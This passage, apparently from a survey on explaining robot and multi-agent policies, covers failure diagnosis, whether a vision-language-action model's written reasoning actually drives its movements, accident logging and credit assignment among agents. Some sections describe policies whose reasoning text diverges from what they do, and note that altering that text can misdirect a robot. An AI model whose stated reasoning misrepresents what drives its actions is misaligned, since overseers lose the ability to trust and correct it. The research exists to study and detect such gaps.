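Body signals mainly help with timing, while images are essential for working out what went wrong. ProTracer's advantage in timing may come partly from the test itself, because the people who marked the correct times also looked at the body signals. On the long recordings, which averaged 54 seconds, ProTracer found the start of the failure within half a second in only 40% of cases and identified the type of failure in 58%. GPT-5, another language model, scored its stated reasons at an average of 69% on the short recordings and 49% on the long ones. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people.

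The diagnosis also doesn't identify the physical cause of a failure. ProTracer reads how far the gripper has opened but not the policy's commands, so an early release looks the same whether the network or the motor caused it. Most of its ten failure types, such as "wrong object" and "closing error", describe what the robot did wrong rather than which part was at fault.

### Policies that write before they move

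Some VLAs write their own explanation before they act, in the form of a short text about the scene and the next step. They then generate the movement from the image, the instruction and this text. DeepThinkVLA, for example, writes a new passage before each set of ten actions. For the task "turn on the stove", it might write that the knob needs turning and that the arm is near the stove.

Such text is attractive for supervision because people can read it and, in principle, correct it. Zawalski and colleagues reported that when they rewrote a policy's text using human feedback, the policy's success rate on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. But people can rely on the text only if it affects the robot's movement. A policy could instead choose a movement from the image alone and produce plausible text that has no effect.

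*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks. All ten share the same scene, so the robot can learn its goal only from language. The researchers made the instruction, the reasoning text or both refer to the wrong objects, and ran 600 trials of each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
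|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, replacing the wrong text with the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points. Every task improved, by 10 to 87 points. The text therefore affects the robot's movement. Trinh and colleagues note that anyone able to alter the text could also misdirect the robot.

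Something besides the text also influences the robot, though. If the robot had relied on the text alone, correct text would have restored success to about 97%. The remaining shortfall was 38 points, while the researchers had predicted 5 to 15. Some of that may come from the conflict between the two texts, or from the way the researchers inserted the replacement. The second row of the table is more worrying for supervision. In about three-quarters of those trials, the robot completed the instructed task even though its reasoning text named the wrong objects, so someone reading only the text would have expected it to do something else.

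The size of the effect depends on the task and the model. In earlier tests on three other sets of tasks, where the scene gives more clues to the goal, wrong text reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which another policy, GraspVLA, was given an instruction that didn't match its reasoning text. GraspVLA did the task described in the text in 94% of trials and never did the one in the instruction.

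### Checking the movement against the plan

A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA to write plans for household tasks. On familiar tasks, the plans from one version were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. They added a check that runs before the robot moves:

1. The policy writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
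2. It proposes ten sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, its success rate was only 45%, though still more than 17 percentage points above that of the next-best method.

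All the tests took place in simulation, where the predictions came from parallel copies of the robot's environment. A physical robot would need an approximate model, which could be wrong. For example, if the model's friction value is too high for the slippery cup, a weak grip could pass the check and the cup would still fall. Wu and colleagues also report that the vision-language model can misjudge fine details of how the gripper touches an object.

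The check makes the text a more reliable prediction of what the robot will do, but it doesn't show that the text describes how the policy chose its movement. For example, the robot might reach for the soup because soup is usually in that spot, and the text would still pass the check.

### Training a policy to give consistent reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy chose its action. They compared Alpamayo, a driving model, before and after further training with reinforcement learning. In 200 driving scenes, the further-trained model often predicted a better path even when its written reasoning had not improved or had become worse.

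They then trained another driving model to give more consistent reasons. It writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a manoeuvre such as "yield", and finally outputs a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the scene, whether each later stage fits the one before it, and whether the path fits the justification. During reinforcement learning, the driving model received reward for passing these checks as well as for predicting an accurate path.

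On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of Pinocchio's outputs passed every check, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for its path and format, but Pinocchio's path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini scored the outputs and had also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from, so Pinocchio may have learned partly to match Gemini's judgments. In a smaller test, those judgments agreed fairly well with those of humans.

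Foutter and colleagues also reported that the training made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as Alpamayo. They used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 scenes. The new model's reasoning and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo's in 4.6%, or about five scenes compared with three. This difference is too small to show that faithful reasoning improves safety. The results are stronger for the path alone, which was appropriate in 32% of cases for the new model and 15% for Alpamayo. In both comparisons the models only predicted a path, so the study doesn't show how they would drive.

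### Why a true statement can be incomplete

Text can influence a movement and still leave out part of its cause. For the text to be a complete account, the image must affect the action only through the text. If $z$ is the text, $o$ the observation and $a$ the action, this means

$$p(a\mid z,o)=p(a\mid z).$$

Suppose a driving model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and brakes. If it brakes less when someone changes the text, the text affected the braking. If it also brakes less when someone removes a patch of ice from the image but leaves the text unchanged, the ice affected the braking too, and the text left it out. Changing only the text would not reveal this. Activation injection could help trace the ice's effect through the network.

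No useful robot can meet the condition in full. Each passage from DeepThinkVLA precedes ten actions of seven numbers each, and a sentence such as "turn the knob on the stove" does not contain those 70 numbers. The network must get the knob's position from the image. A more realistic expectation is that the text gives a complete account of the robot's goal and its reasons for choosing it, while other methods explain the movement.

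Foutter and colleagues prove that a policy whose actions follow from its text would pass all of their checks, but a policy can also pass while choosing its actions in another way.

When the robot dropped the cup, its text might have been "carry the cup to the shelf". This would be true and may well have guided the arm, but it leaves out that the force of 4 newtons was too weak to hold the cup.

### When people need an explanation

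The best time for an explanation depends partly on how much attention people can spare. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on a 2024 seminar, says one group argued that a system should offer an explanation only when the benefit outweighs the effort of understanding it. Good times include before the system takes an action it can't reverse, before an action whose outcome is very uncertain, and when the system is unsure about its surroundings. Afterwards, the system can detect an unexpected outcome more easily than it can detect that its behaviour surprised someone, because detecting surprise requires knowing what that person expected.

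The group suggested watching for a sudden change in the estimated value of the robot's situation. This is harder with a camera, because the picture may look normal for some time after the mistake. The ProTracer study tested an alarm of this kind on recorded failures. The alarm tended to go off late, and it went off within half a second of the start in fewer than 2% of failures.

Physical events also leave little time for explanation. A cup that falls from 80 centimetres lands in 0.4 seconds, so a useful warning has to come before the robot moves the cup, and a full account has to wait until afterwards. ProTracer, for example, takes 40 to 60 seconds to analyse one recording. A robot arm can often pause safely above a table to explain, but a car in traffic or a humanoid in mid-stride usually can't.

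Risk also limits what people can test afterwards. Repeating the accident with hot coffee could injure someone, so an engineer might use an empty cup instead. But if the empty cup weighs 1.5 newtons, the grip that can hold 3.2 newtons won't drop it, and the engineer won't see the fault.

There is less evidence about which explanations people want. At the same seminar, Claudia Goldman described an online study in which over 800 people experienced simulated automated driving. Messages shown at different times described the next manoeuvre, compared it with an alternative or gave information about its value. They increased understanding and trust, with significant gains reported for people over 60 who had used automated driving features and did not distrust them beforehand. Greater trust is good only if the system is trustworthy, however, and because the researchers chose the messages, the study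 shows how people respond to explanations but not what they would ask.

People's questions can be ambiguous. "Why did you open the gripper?" could mean "why didn't you keep it closed?" or "why didn't you wait until you reached the shelf?" The seminar group suggested assuming that people have a small change to the robot's behavior in mind. For the dropped cup, both readings are small changes, so the robot would do better to ask which one the person means.

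### What an accident inquiry needs

An inquiry has to distinguish between the possible causes, which requires much more than a video and the robot's own account. For the dropped cup, the most useful records would be:

- sensor readings, with the time the sensor took them and the time the network received them;
- the commands sent to the motors, and the finger positions and motor currents that followed;
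- recordings of sound and contact forces;
- the exact version of the network, the instruction and any random numbers it used, so that engineers can reproduce its commands;
- the reasoning text that the network used to generate the movement;
- the simulator's settings, including friction, and the robot's calibration and repair history.

The motor's clock and the network's clock must also be synchronized. Suppose the gripper opened 0.05 seconds after the network sent the command. If the motor's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the network's, the logs will show the gripper opening 0.05 seconds before the command, and a mistake by the policy will look like a motor fault.

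A log should record both the reasoning text the network writes and the text it later uses, because the text may change in between. Trinh and colleagues made such a change in their experiment. A log that keeps only the original text could show a correct plan followed by a movement that the plan doesn't explain.

A language model can help investigators search hours of recordings for the likely moment of failure, but given the error rates above, they should check its account against the original data. They should also keep the cup and the finger pads, because the robot's logs may not show the friction between them.

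## Which agent was responsible for a team's result

When a team of robots fails, an investigator has to find out which robot was responsible before looking for the faulty part. Developers often train a team on one shared reward, such as the number of parcels it delivers. Every robot receives the same reward, so the reward doesn't show whether they all helped or one of them did nothing.

### Sharing out the credit for moving a box

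Suppose three robots earn a reward of 1 for moving a box. The box moves only if robot 1 pushes and at least one of robots 2 and 3 pushes too. All three push, and the box moves.

Shapley values can divide a team's reward among its agents, just as they divided an action among input features earlier. The formula is the same, but the players are now the agents, and $v(C)$ is the expected reward when only the agents in group $C$ take part.

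The three robots can join in six orders. Robot 2 changes the result only if it joins after robot 1 and before robot 3. This happens in one of the six orders, so robot 2's share is 1/6. By symmetry, robot 3's share is also 1/6. Robot 1 changes the result in the four orders where it doesn't join first, so its share is 2/3.

A simpler method removes one robot at a time from the full team and scores it by how much the reward falls. Removing robot 1 lowers the reward by 1. Removing either robot 2 or robot 3 doesn't lower it, because the other is still pushing. The scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0.

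An operator planning repairs needs the second answer, which shows that the team can lose either robot 2 or robot 3, but not robot 1. It doesn't show whether the team can lose both. The scores also don't have to add up to the reward, since if two robots were both essential, each would score 1. Shapley values always add up to the reward, and they give the two interchangeable robots some credit, so they are better for comparing roles across a team. But they don't predict the effect of a breakdown, because no single removal in this example lowers the reward by 1/6.

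### What an absent robot does

Both methods need a rule for what a robot does when it is "absent". For example, three robots might each carry 10 parcels an hour through the same narrow corridor. The invented figures below show robot 3's contribution under four rules.

| Robot 3 when absent | Team's parcels per hour | Robot 3's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the corridor | 0 | 30 |
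| Moves at random, blocking the corridor half the time | 10 | 20 |
| Leaves the building | 20 | 10 |
| Follows another policy that works equally well | 30 | 0 |

Each row tests something different. The first covers a breakdown on the spot, the third tests whether the team needs a third robot, and the fourth tests whether this policy is better than a substitute.

Many games have a "do nothing" command, but continuous control often has no equivalent. A drone with zero thrust falls, and an arm with zero torque drops its end of a shared load. To simulate the arm's absence, an engineer could make it hold its position instead, but it would still be supporting the load.

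### Predators and apple pickers

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three of these rules in simulation: an absent agent did nothing, acted at random, or copied the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. They used two environments with discrete actions. In one, three predators chased a faster prey. In the other, Harvest, six agents picked apples and had to avoid stripping the trees bare, because a bare tree stops producing.

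In Harvest, five agents had similar Shapley values and the sixth had a value near zero. On screen, the sixth agent wandered around without picking apples. Deleting it left the team's reward at about 450 and hardly changed the other agents' Shapley values. The deletion is good evidence that the sixth agent was superfluous, because it didn't depend on a rule for simulating an agent's absence.

The size of the values did depend on the rule. Doing nothing and copying a teammate gave values that differed by 73.1 reward units on average, which is large when five useful agents share a reward of about 450. The values from random actions and copied actions differed by 20.5. Heuillet and colleagues recommend doing nothing, because agents acting at random incur penalties and can destroy trees. That rule is sensible on an open map, but in the corridor it would give robot 3 credit just for not being in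 the way.

In the predator task, ranking the predators by their values gave the same order as ranking them by how often they caught the prey. This held when the predators were equally fast and when one was much faster. Catches are an imperfect check, though, because a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without catching anything.

Calculating exact values requires evaluating every possible group of agents. As with features, each extra agent doubles the number of groups, so six agents form 64 groups and 27 agents form 134 million. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sampled groups at random and, for each sample, ran one episode with the agent being scored and one without it. With 1,000 samples per agent, the estimates for equally fast predators were within 5% of the exact values on average. In the test with predators of different speeds, the error for the slowest was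 53%, mainly because its exact value was close to zero.

Even so, taking 1,000 samples for each of five agents in Harvest required 10,000 episodes and about ten hours. At a minute per episode, physical robots would have to run for about a week without a break, with teammates missing most of the time. The result would also be an average over many episodes, and Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain a single episode or action.

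### Removing one agent for one step

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a much cheaper measure. At each step, they copy the simulator once for every agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing while the others act normally. An agent's importance is the average loss of immediate reward,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^t-r^t_{-i}\big),$$

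where $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward in the copy where agent $i$ does nothing. A team of 20 needs 20 copies per step. By comparison, exact Shapley values for 20 agents took about two hours for a single step.

The main tests of the measure used two grid-based tasks, gathering food and moving shelves in a warehouse. The measure correlated strongly with exact Shapley values and with each agent's individual reward, which the simulator recorded but did not give to the agents. In a version of the food task where three agents had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, it ranked them correctly.

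These tasks suit the measure because the reward arrives at the moment an agent acts. In football, the reward comes when the ball crosses the line, some time after the shot. If any player did nothing during that step, the goal would still count, so neither the scorer nor the player who passed the ball would get credit. A robot's commands have the same problem because each lasts only a short time. The measure also removes only one agent at a time, so it would give robots 2 and 3 no credit for the box.

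Mahjoub and colleagues used their measure to study why the training algorithm MAA2C had beaten MAPPO at gathering food, although MAPPO's single-agent version usually beats MAA2C's. The agents trained with MAA2C were more equal in importance. This suggests that they cooperated better, but the comparison comes from one training run and doesn't show that equality caused the better result.

Unequal importance isn't always a fault. In a simulated battle, the best known strategy requires some soldiers to die early. They can't contribute after that, so their average importance is low even though the strategy depends on their deaths.

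### Letting unimportant agents act at random

StateMask, described earlier, finds when a single agent can act randomly without losing reward. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to find which agents in a team can act randomly without reducing the team's reward. Its method, EMAI, gives each agent its own mask and trains all the masks together to keep the team's reward close to normal, with a small bonus for each action they randomise. An agent is important at a given step if its mask is unlikely to randomise its action.

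Training the masks together lets them account for teammates and delayed effects, which the one-step measure misses. But masks can give interchangeable robots different scores, just as they can with interchangeable moments. If a masked robot never pushed the box, the best solution would be to mask either robot 2 or robot 3 and keep the other. Robots 1, 2 and 3 would then score either 1, 1 and 0 or 1, 0 and 1, although robots 2 and 3 have identical roles.

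Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football tasks and two navigation tasks. They compared it with StateMask, with a method based on learned values and with one based on gradients. When they randomised the action of the agent each method ranked highest, EMAI's choices changed the reward by 11% to 118% more than the other methods' did. As with StateMask, this test favours the method that trained on random actions.

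Two other tests used different interventions. One added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. The other replaced that agent's action with one recorded in a similar situation during a high-scoring episode, to try to improve the team's performance.

| Task | Change under attack: EMAI | Change under attack: best alternative | Change after repair: EMAI | Change after repair: best alternative |
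|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| Football counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Navigation with communication | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

EMAI gave the largest change in all seven tasks, so its rankings are useful for more than predicting the effect of random actions. The navigation repair result is weak, however, because its standard deviation was 1.11. In a survey of 36 people, 75% said EMAI's choices matched their intuition best, and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy. The method accepts continuous actions, which it randomises within the allowed range, but the researchers did not test it on physical robots.

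*MAGIC-MASK* describes a method that also uses masks, but it is better at showing *when* a team is at risk than *who* is responsible. Agents learn their policies and masks at the same time and share which states they have already tested. Since the masks help shape the policies, the method can't explain a team that is already trained. In the Pong experiments, each agent plays in its own copy of the game.

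The method's main comparison covered Connect 4, Pong, a card game and highway driving. Randomising actions at the states it marked as critical reduced the reward by 15% to 16%, compared with 13% to 15% for the best of four alternatives, which included StateMask. On a football task, the reward fell by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for EMAI. The paper is inconsistent about whether a larger drop is better. It says that a larger drop shows that a method found more critical states, but it also presents the smallest drop as an advantage of its method, and its results table marks smaller drops as better. The first reading fits the test. Under the second, the method did worse than the alternatives. The experiments involved at most four agents and no human participants.

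### When one agent acts through another

An action can also affect the outcome by changing what other agents do. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies, but the patient would have lived if the AI had suggested treatment E.

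Changing the AI's suggestion to E could save the patient in two very different ways. E might be a better treatment, which the clinician would also have accepted. Or E might be just as bad as the original suggestion, but so clearly wrong that the clinician would have overridden it with something that worked. The total effect is the same in both cases.

To separate them, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

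1. In the first, the AI suggests E, and they note what the clinician would do from then on.
2. The second is what actually happened.
3. In the third, the AI's suggestions are the ones it actually made, but the clinician does what they noted in the first version.

The effect through the clinician is the difference between the second and third versions. If E is a better treatment, the clinician accepts C again in the third version and the patient still dies, so the effect is 0. If the clinician would have overridden E, the clinician overrides C in the third version and the patient lives, so the effect is 1. An engineer could ask the same question about two arms carrying a table to find out whether slowing the first arm would have helped directly or only by making the second arm slow down.

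In a sepsis simulator, researchers looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.8. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly often, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician, so much of their benefit came from changing the clinician's behaviour.

Unlike an average Shapley value, this measure can explain a single recorded episode. But it needs a causal model of chance, like the earlier method that replays an episode with the luck held fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if each variable's possible values have a known order and if a larger random influence never moves a variable down that order. In a test with six agents moving through a network of points, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. The theory also assumes that every variable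 has finitely many possible values, so it doesn't yet cover joint angles or torques.

When several agents respond to an action, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide the effect among them. The method has an "absent" agent repeat its recorded actions, which avoids the choice between idle and random behaviour. The division is the only one that satisfies four conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole effect and that agents with equal roles get equal shares.

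### Whether value-factorization networks explain contributions

Some teams already contain networks that appear to divide the reward. A value-decomposition network (VDN) gives each agent its own value $Q_i$ and trains the sum to predict the team's return:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=Q_1+Q_2+\cdots+Q_n.$$

QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. In both methods, each agent can choose the action with its own highest value, and together these choices maximise the team's estimated return. This helps with decentralised execution, but it doesn't make $Q_i$ a measure of agent $i$'s contribution.

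For example, adding 5 to all of robot 1's values in a VDN and subtracting 5 from all of robot 2's changes neither the total nor each robot's best action, so both versions fit the training data equally well. The difference between a robot's values for pushing and not pushing is more informative, because the shift doesn't affect it. If a VDN learned from equal numbers of all eight combinations of robots pushing and not pushing, this difference would be 0.75 for robot 1 and 0.25 for each of the others in the best fit. But a trained team that always pushes provides no data about the alternatives. In QMIX, even these differences are hard to compare between agents, because the network can rescale each agent's values.

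The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this doubt. Ranking agents by learned values was less effective than EMAI in every task, and repairs based on those rankings made the football counter-attack worse by 0.63. Mahjoub and colleagues add that these learned values are hard to connect to particular actions and later rewards, and don't transfer easily between training algorithms.

More interpretable versions combine the agents' values in a form that people can read. NA²Q, which Liu, Zhu and Chen published in 2023, uses an additive model. If $p_i$ is 1 when robot $i$ pushes and 0 otherwise, a readable formula for the box is

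$$r=p_1p_2+p_1p_3-p_1p_2p_3.$$

The formula shows that the team earns no reward without robot 1 and that robots 2 and 3 can replace each other. It doesn't determine how to divide the credit for a term that involves several robots. Shapley values split each term equally among its robots, which gives robot 1 a share of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. A learned formula would describe only the network's estimate of the reward, which may be wrong.

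*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead compares the team's learned Q-value before and after changing one agent's action, while keeping the others' actions fixed. This estimates the agent's contribution without running the team again, but robots 2 and 3 would again score zero. Poupart and colleagues suggest studying the weights of mixing networks such as QMIX's to find groups of agents with similar roles. That may be a more realistic use of the weights than measuring contributions.

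### Causal contribution and blame

Heuillet and colleagues suggest that the public might see Shapley values as a measure of each agent's worth, which would make agents accountable for how well the system works. But an agent can contribute to a result without being to blame for it. Suppose the three robots push the box onto a visitor's foot. Robot 1 has the largest causal share because the box can't move without it. Yet the box may have blocked robot 1's view of the visitor, while robot 2's camera showed the visitor clearly. Or an operator may have switched off the stop signal for all three robots.

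To assign blame for the accident, investigators have to ask what each robot could observe, what its designers intended it to do and what else it could have done. They may find that a designer, an operator or a maintenance firm was responsible. A robot's share of the reward includes none of this information. If the reward counts only moved boxes, the accident doesn't affect the shares, so investigators would first have to measure how much each robot contributed to the injury.

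Similarly, an effect of 1 through the clinician means that a different response would have saved the patient. It doesn't mean that the clinician was careless, because treatment C may have looked reasonable at the time.

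## Explaining how a team coordinates and communicates

Scores for individual robots show how much each one contributed, but not how the robots coordinated. An operator may also want to know which robots work together, in what order the team does its tasks, and what effect the robots' messages have.

Explaining each robot separately can give wrong answers to such questions. Suppose two rescue robots begin every mission in one of three ways:

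| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Fights the fire | Rescues the victim | 40% |
| Rescues the victim | Fights the fire | 30% |
| Removes an obstacle | Fights the fire | 30% |

Fighting the fire is the most common first task for both robot 1 (40%) and robot 2 (60%). Summarizing each robot separately would suggest that both go to the fire, which never happens. In the most common joint plan, robot 2 does its less common task. Multiplying the separate percentages is also misleading, because it gives a 24% chance that both robots fight the fire first.

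### Teams with a single controller

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Boggess, Kraus and Feng started with centralized teams, in which one policy observes every robot and chooses all their actions. They ran the policy and described each moment by yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot had found a victim. They then grouped moments with the same feature values into one state and counted how often the team moved from each state to another.

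For three robots, this gave 63 states and 577 transitions, too many to read. They therefore kept only the most probable route from start to finish. If $p_t$ is the probability of the transition at step $t$, this route maximises the product of the $p_t$, which is the same as minimising

$$\sum_t -\log p_t .$$

A standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable route. A chart then lists the tasks completed along that route, with a row for each robot. Because every state describes the whole team, the chart avoids the mistake in the rescue example. In a study of 116 people, participants correctly answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions with charts and 0.9 with animations of the most probable route.

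The same paper describes a program that answers questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The program compares states where the robots do the task with states where they don't, then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to find a short logical formula that separates them. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so Boggess and her co-authors kept only the robots and features relevant to the question. Every answer then took less than four seconds, even with 19 robots, whereas "when" questions took more than an hour in four of nine test cases without this filter.

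The filter also raised participants' scores from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6, partly because the filtered answers mentioned cooperation. But a person has to tell the filter which tasks need which robots, so an explanation that a rescue needs both a drone and a ground robot partly repeats what the developers supplied.

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) extended this to questions about order, such as "Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle before robot 2 fights the fire alone?" The program looks for a route that follows the plan in the question. If it finds none, it runs the policy ten more times from the states that come closest to the plan. If the plan still never occurs, the program explains why a task failed and changes the plan as little as possible, repeating this until the plan works. One answer might be that the team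 must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot 1 needs robot 3's help to rescue the victim.

In a study of 88 people, participants answered 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with these explanations, compared with 0.6 with an adapted single-agent method. The adapted method explained only the first failure, so participants sometimes lacked the information they needed. The program's "no" answers are less reliable than its "yes" answers because it can miss plans the team rarely follows. If the team follows a plan in 5% of runs, ten extra runs will miss it about 60% of the time.

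### Building a diagram from separate logs

Under decentralized execution, each robot has its own policy and log, and there may be no shared clock for combining the logs. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore start from the list of tasks each robot completed in one episode. They infer these tasks from rewards and state changes, and assume that robots sharing a task finish it at the same time.

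Suppose the lists are as follows:

- Robot 1: fire, obstacle, victim.
- Robot 2: fire, victim.
- Robot 3: stairs.

The algorithm builds a Hasse diagram, a drawing that shows which things must come before others and leaves the rest unordered:

1. Create a node for each of robot 1's tasks and join them with arrows in the order robot 1 did them.
2. Add robot 2's name to the existing fire and victim nodes, and draw an arrow from fire to victim.
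3. Create a node for robot 3's task, with an arrow from the start.
4. Remove any arrow whose ends are also connected by a longer route. The arrow from fire to victim goes, because the route through the obstacle already shows that order.

The result, with each robot's number under its tasks, is

$$\text{start}\to\underset{1,2}{\text{fire}}\to\underset{1}{\text{obstacle}}\to\underset{1,2}{\text{victim}},\qquad \text{start}\to\underset{3}{\text{stairs}} .$$

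Robots 1 and 2 cooperated on the fire and the rescue. No route in the diagram connects the stairs to the other tasks, so robot 3 could have checked the stairs before the fire, after the rescue or at any time in between. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram never contradicts a robot's own list and that each robot's full list appears along some route.

The algorithm matches tasks by name, so each event needs its own label to prevent errors when robots repeat tasks. Without unique labels, two robots that separately deliver parcels to the same shelf will seem to have cooperated. If they visit two shelves in opposite orders, the arrows will form a loop, which a Hasse diagram can't contain.

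### How unordered tasks become "may" statements

The program uses diagrams from many episodes to answer questions such as "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" It finds the rescue in each diagram and marks any task with no route to or from it as uncertain. When it compares nodes, it treats uncertain tasks as completed so that it doesn't overlook a possible requirement. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then finds a formula, and a template uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are uncertain.

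For the small diagram, the answer could be that the team must put out the fire and remove the obstacle, and may need to check the stairs. Other questions work in a similar way:

- **"Why don't robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim when only the fire is out?"** The program compares this situation with successful rescues and lists what is missing. The team must remove the obstacle and may need to check the stairs.
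- **"What do the robots do after fighting the fire?"** The program lists tasks that come directly afterwards as certain, and unordered tasks as possible. The robots remove the obstacle, and may check the stairs.

"Must" is stronger than the evidence supports. Robot 1 may have fought the fire first because it was nearby, and its log would look the same if the fire had blocked the way to the victim. More episodes would help only if the order of the two tasks varied. An engineer could run a simulation in which the fire never goes out and see whether the robots still rescue the victim. A shared clock would show when robot 3 checked the stairs, but not whether the rescue depended on that check.

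The word "certain" is also misleading in answers about what happens next. The program combines the next tasks from all the diagrams, so it lists a task that came next in one episode out of 100 alongside tasks that always came next. In the largest foraging test, it listed eight of the nine tasks as certain to come next, although the average diagram had only about one arrow per node.

### Evidence for the diagrams

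Boggess and colleagues compared their diagrams with a baseline that draws a separate graph of task sequences for each robot.

| Test | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates that open doors | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

However, each diagram covers one episode, while the baseline covers 100. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, and showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline. The researchers suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but here each diagram occurred only once. They also sort the diagrams into six types by number of arrows, but diagrams with the same number can have very different task orders.

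All four tests used gridworlds. In the warehouse, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones, which the researchers attribute to the robots working largely asynchronously. If each robot makes its own deliveries, the logs contain little information about the order of events across the team. The answer accurately reflects this uncertainty, but an operator can't do much with 153 conditions that may matter.

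In a study of 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They saw tables of who did what and a list of ordering rules for the three most frequent plans, rather than the diagrams. The result is therefore evidence that the information in the diagrams is useful, but not that the drawings are. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness.

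In a second study, 21 people made significantly better predictions with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated them higher on all seven measures. Some questions asked which tasks *could* happen next, and the baseline answers left out uncertain tasks. The study therefore shows that "may" statements are useful, at least when there are few of them.

### What a continuous robot team would need

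This method can handle continuous actions because the diagram uses only completed tasks, but it is hard to tell when a robot has completed one. In a gridworld, a reward can mark the exact step, whereas a deployed robot may receive no reward. Even "obstacle removed" needs a definition of how far the obstacle must move and for how long.

Jin and colleagues extract key moments from a single robot's recorded motion. But a key moment may not mark a completed task, since a gripper may open because the robot has placed a cup or because it is dropping one. A detector of completed team tasks must also work out which robots took part and whether their logs refer to the same event. Two arms putting down a table might finish 0.2 seconds apart, which breaks the assumption that robots finish a shared task at the same time.

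Detection errors also add up over a mission. A detector that is right about each task 95% of the time, with independent errors, will be right about all 19 tasks in only 38% of missions. A single error can change an explanation. For example, if the detector misses the removal of the obstacle, the answer about the rescue will no longer mention it. The method also can't represent a finished task becoming unfinished, as when a fire that was put out starts again.

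### Testing what messages do

Agents in a team can also learn to send each other messages, often in symbols with no agreed meaning. People usually interpret a symbol by looking at when an agent sends it. If a robot sends symbol 3 before turning left, they might label it "turning left." But even if the label is right, the other robots may ignore the message, as the 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out.

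Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that this can happen. Two agents saw a table of payoffs that changed every round, exchanged messages and then chose actions. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action, with zero meaning nothing. In the smallest games, they compared several ways of training the agents:

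| Training | Information about the sender's next action |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 |
| Random messages delivered instead of the real ones | 0.20 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 |

The messages were just as informative when the other agent never received them. This happened because the action and the message came from the same hidden layers, which learned to separate situations by the best action. Even an untrained message output therefore tended to produce different messages for different actions.

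To find out whether an agent listens, the researchers changed the message it received while keeping everything else the same. For one situation, the effect of the message can be written as

$$I(m;a)=\sum_{m,a}p(m)\,p(a\mid m)\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)},$$

where $m$ is the message and $a$ is the receiver's action. The result is zero if the message never changes the probabilities of the receiver's actions. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect.

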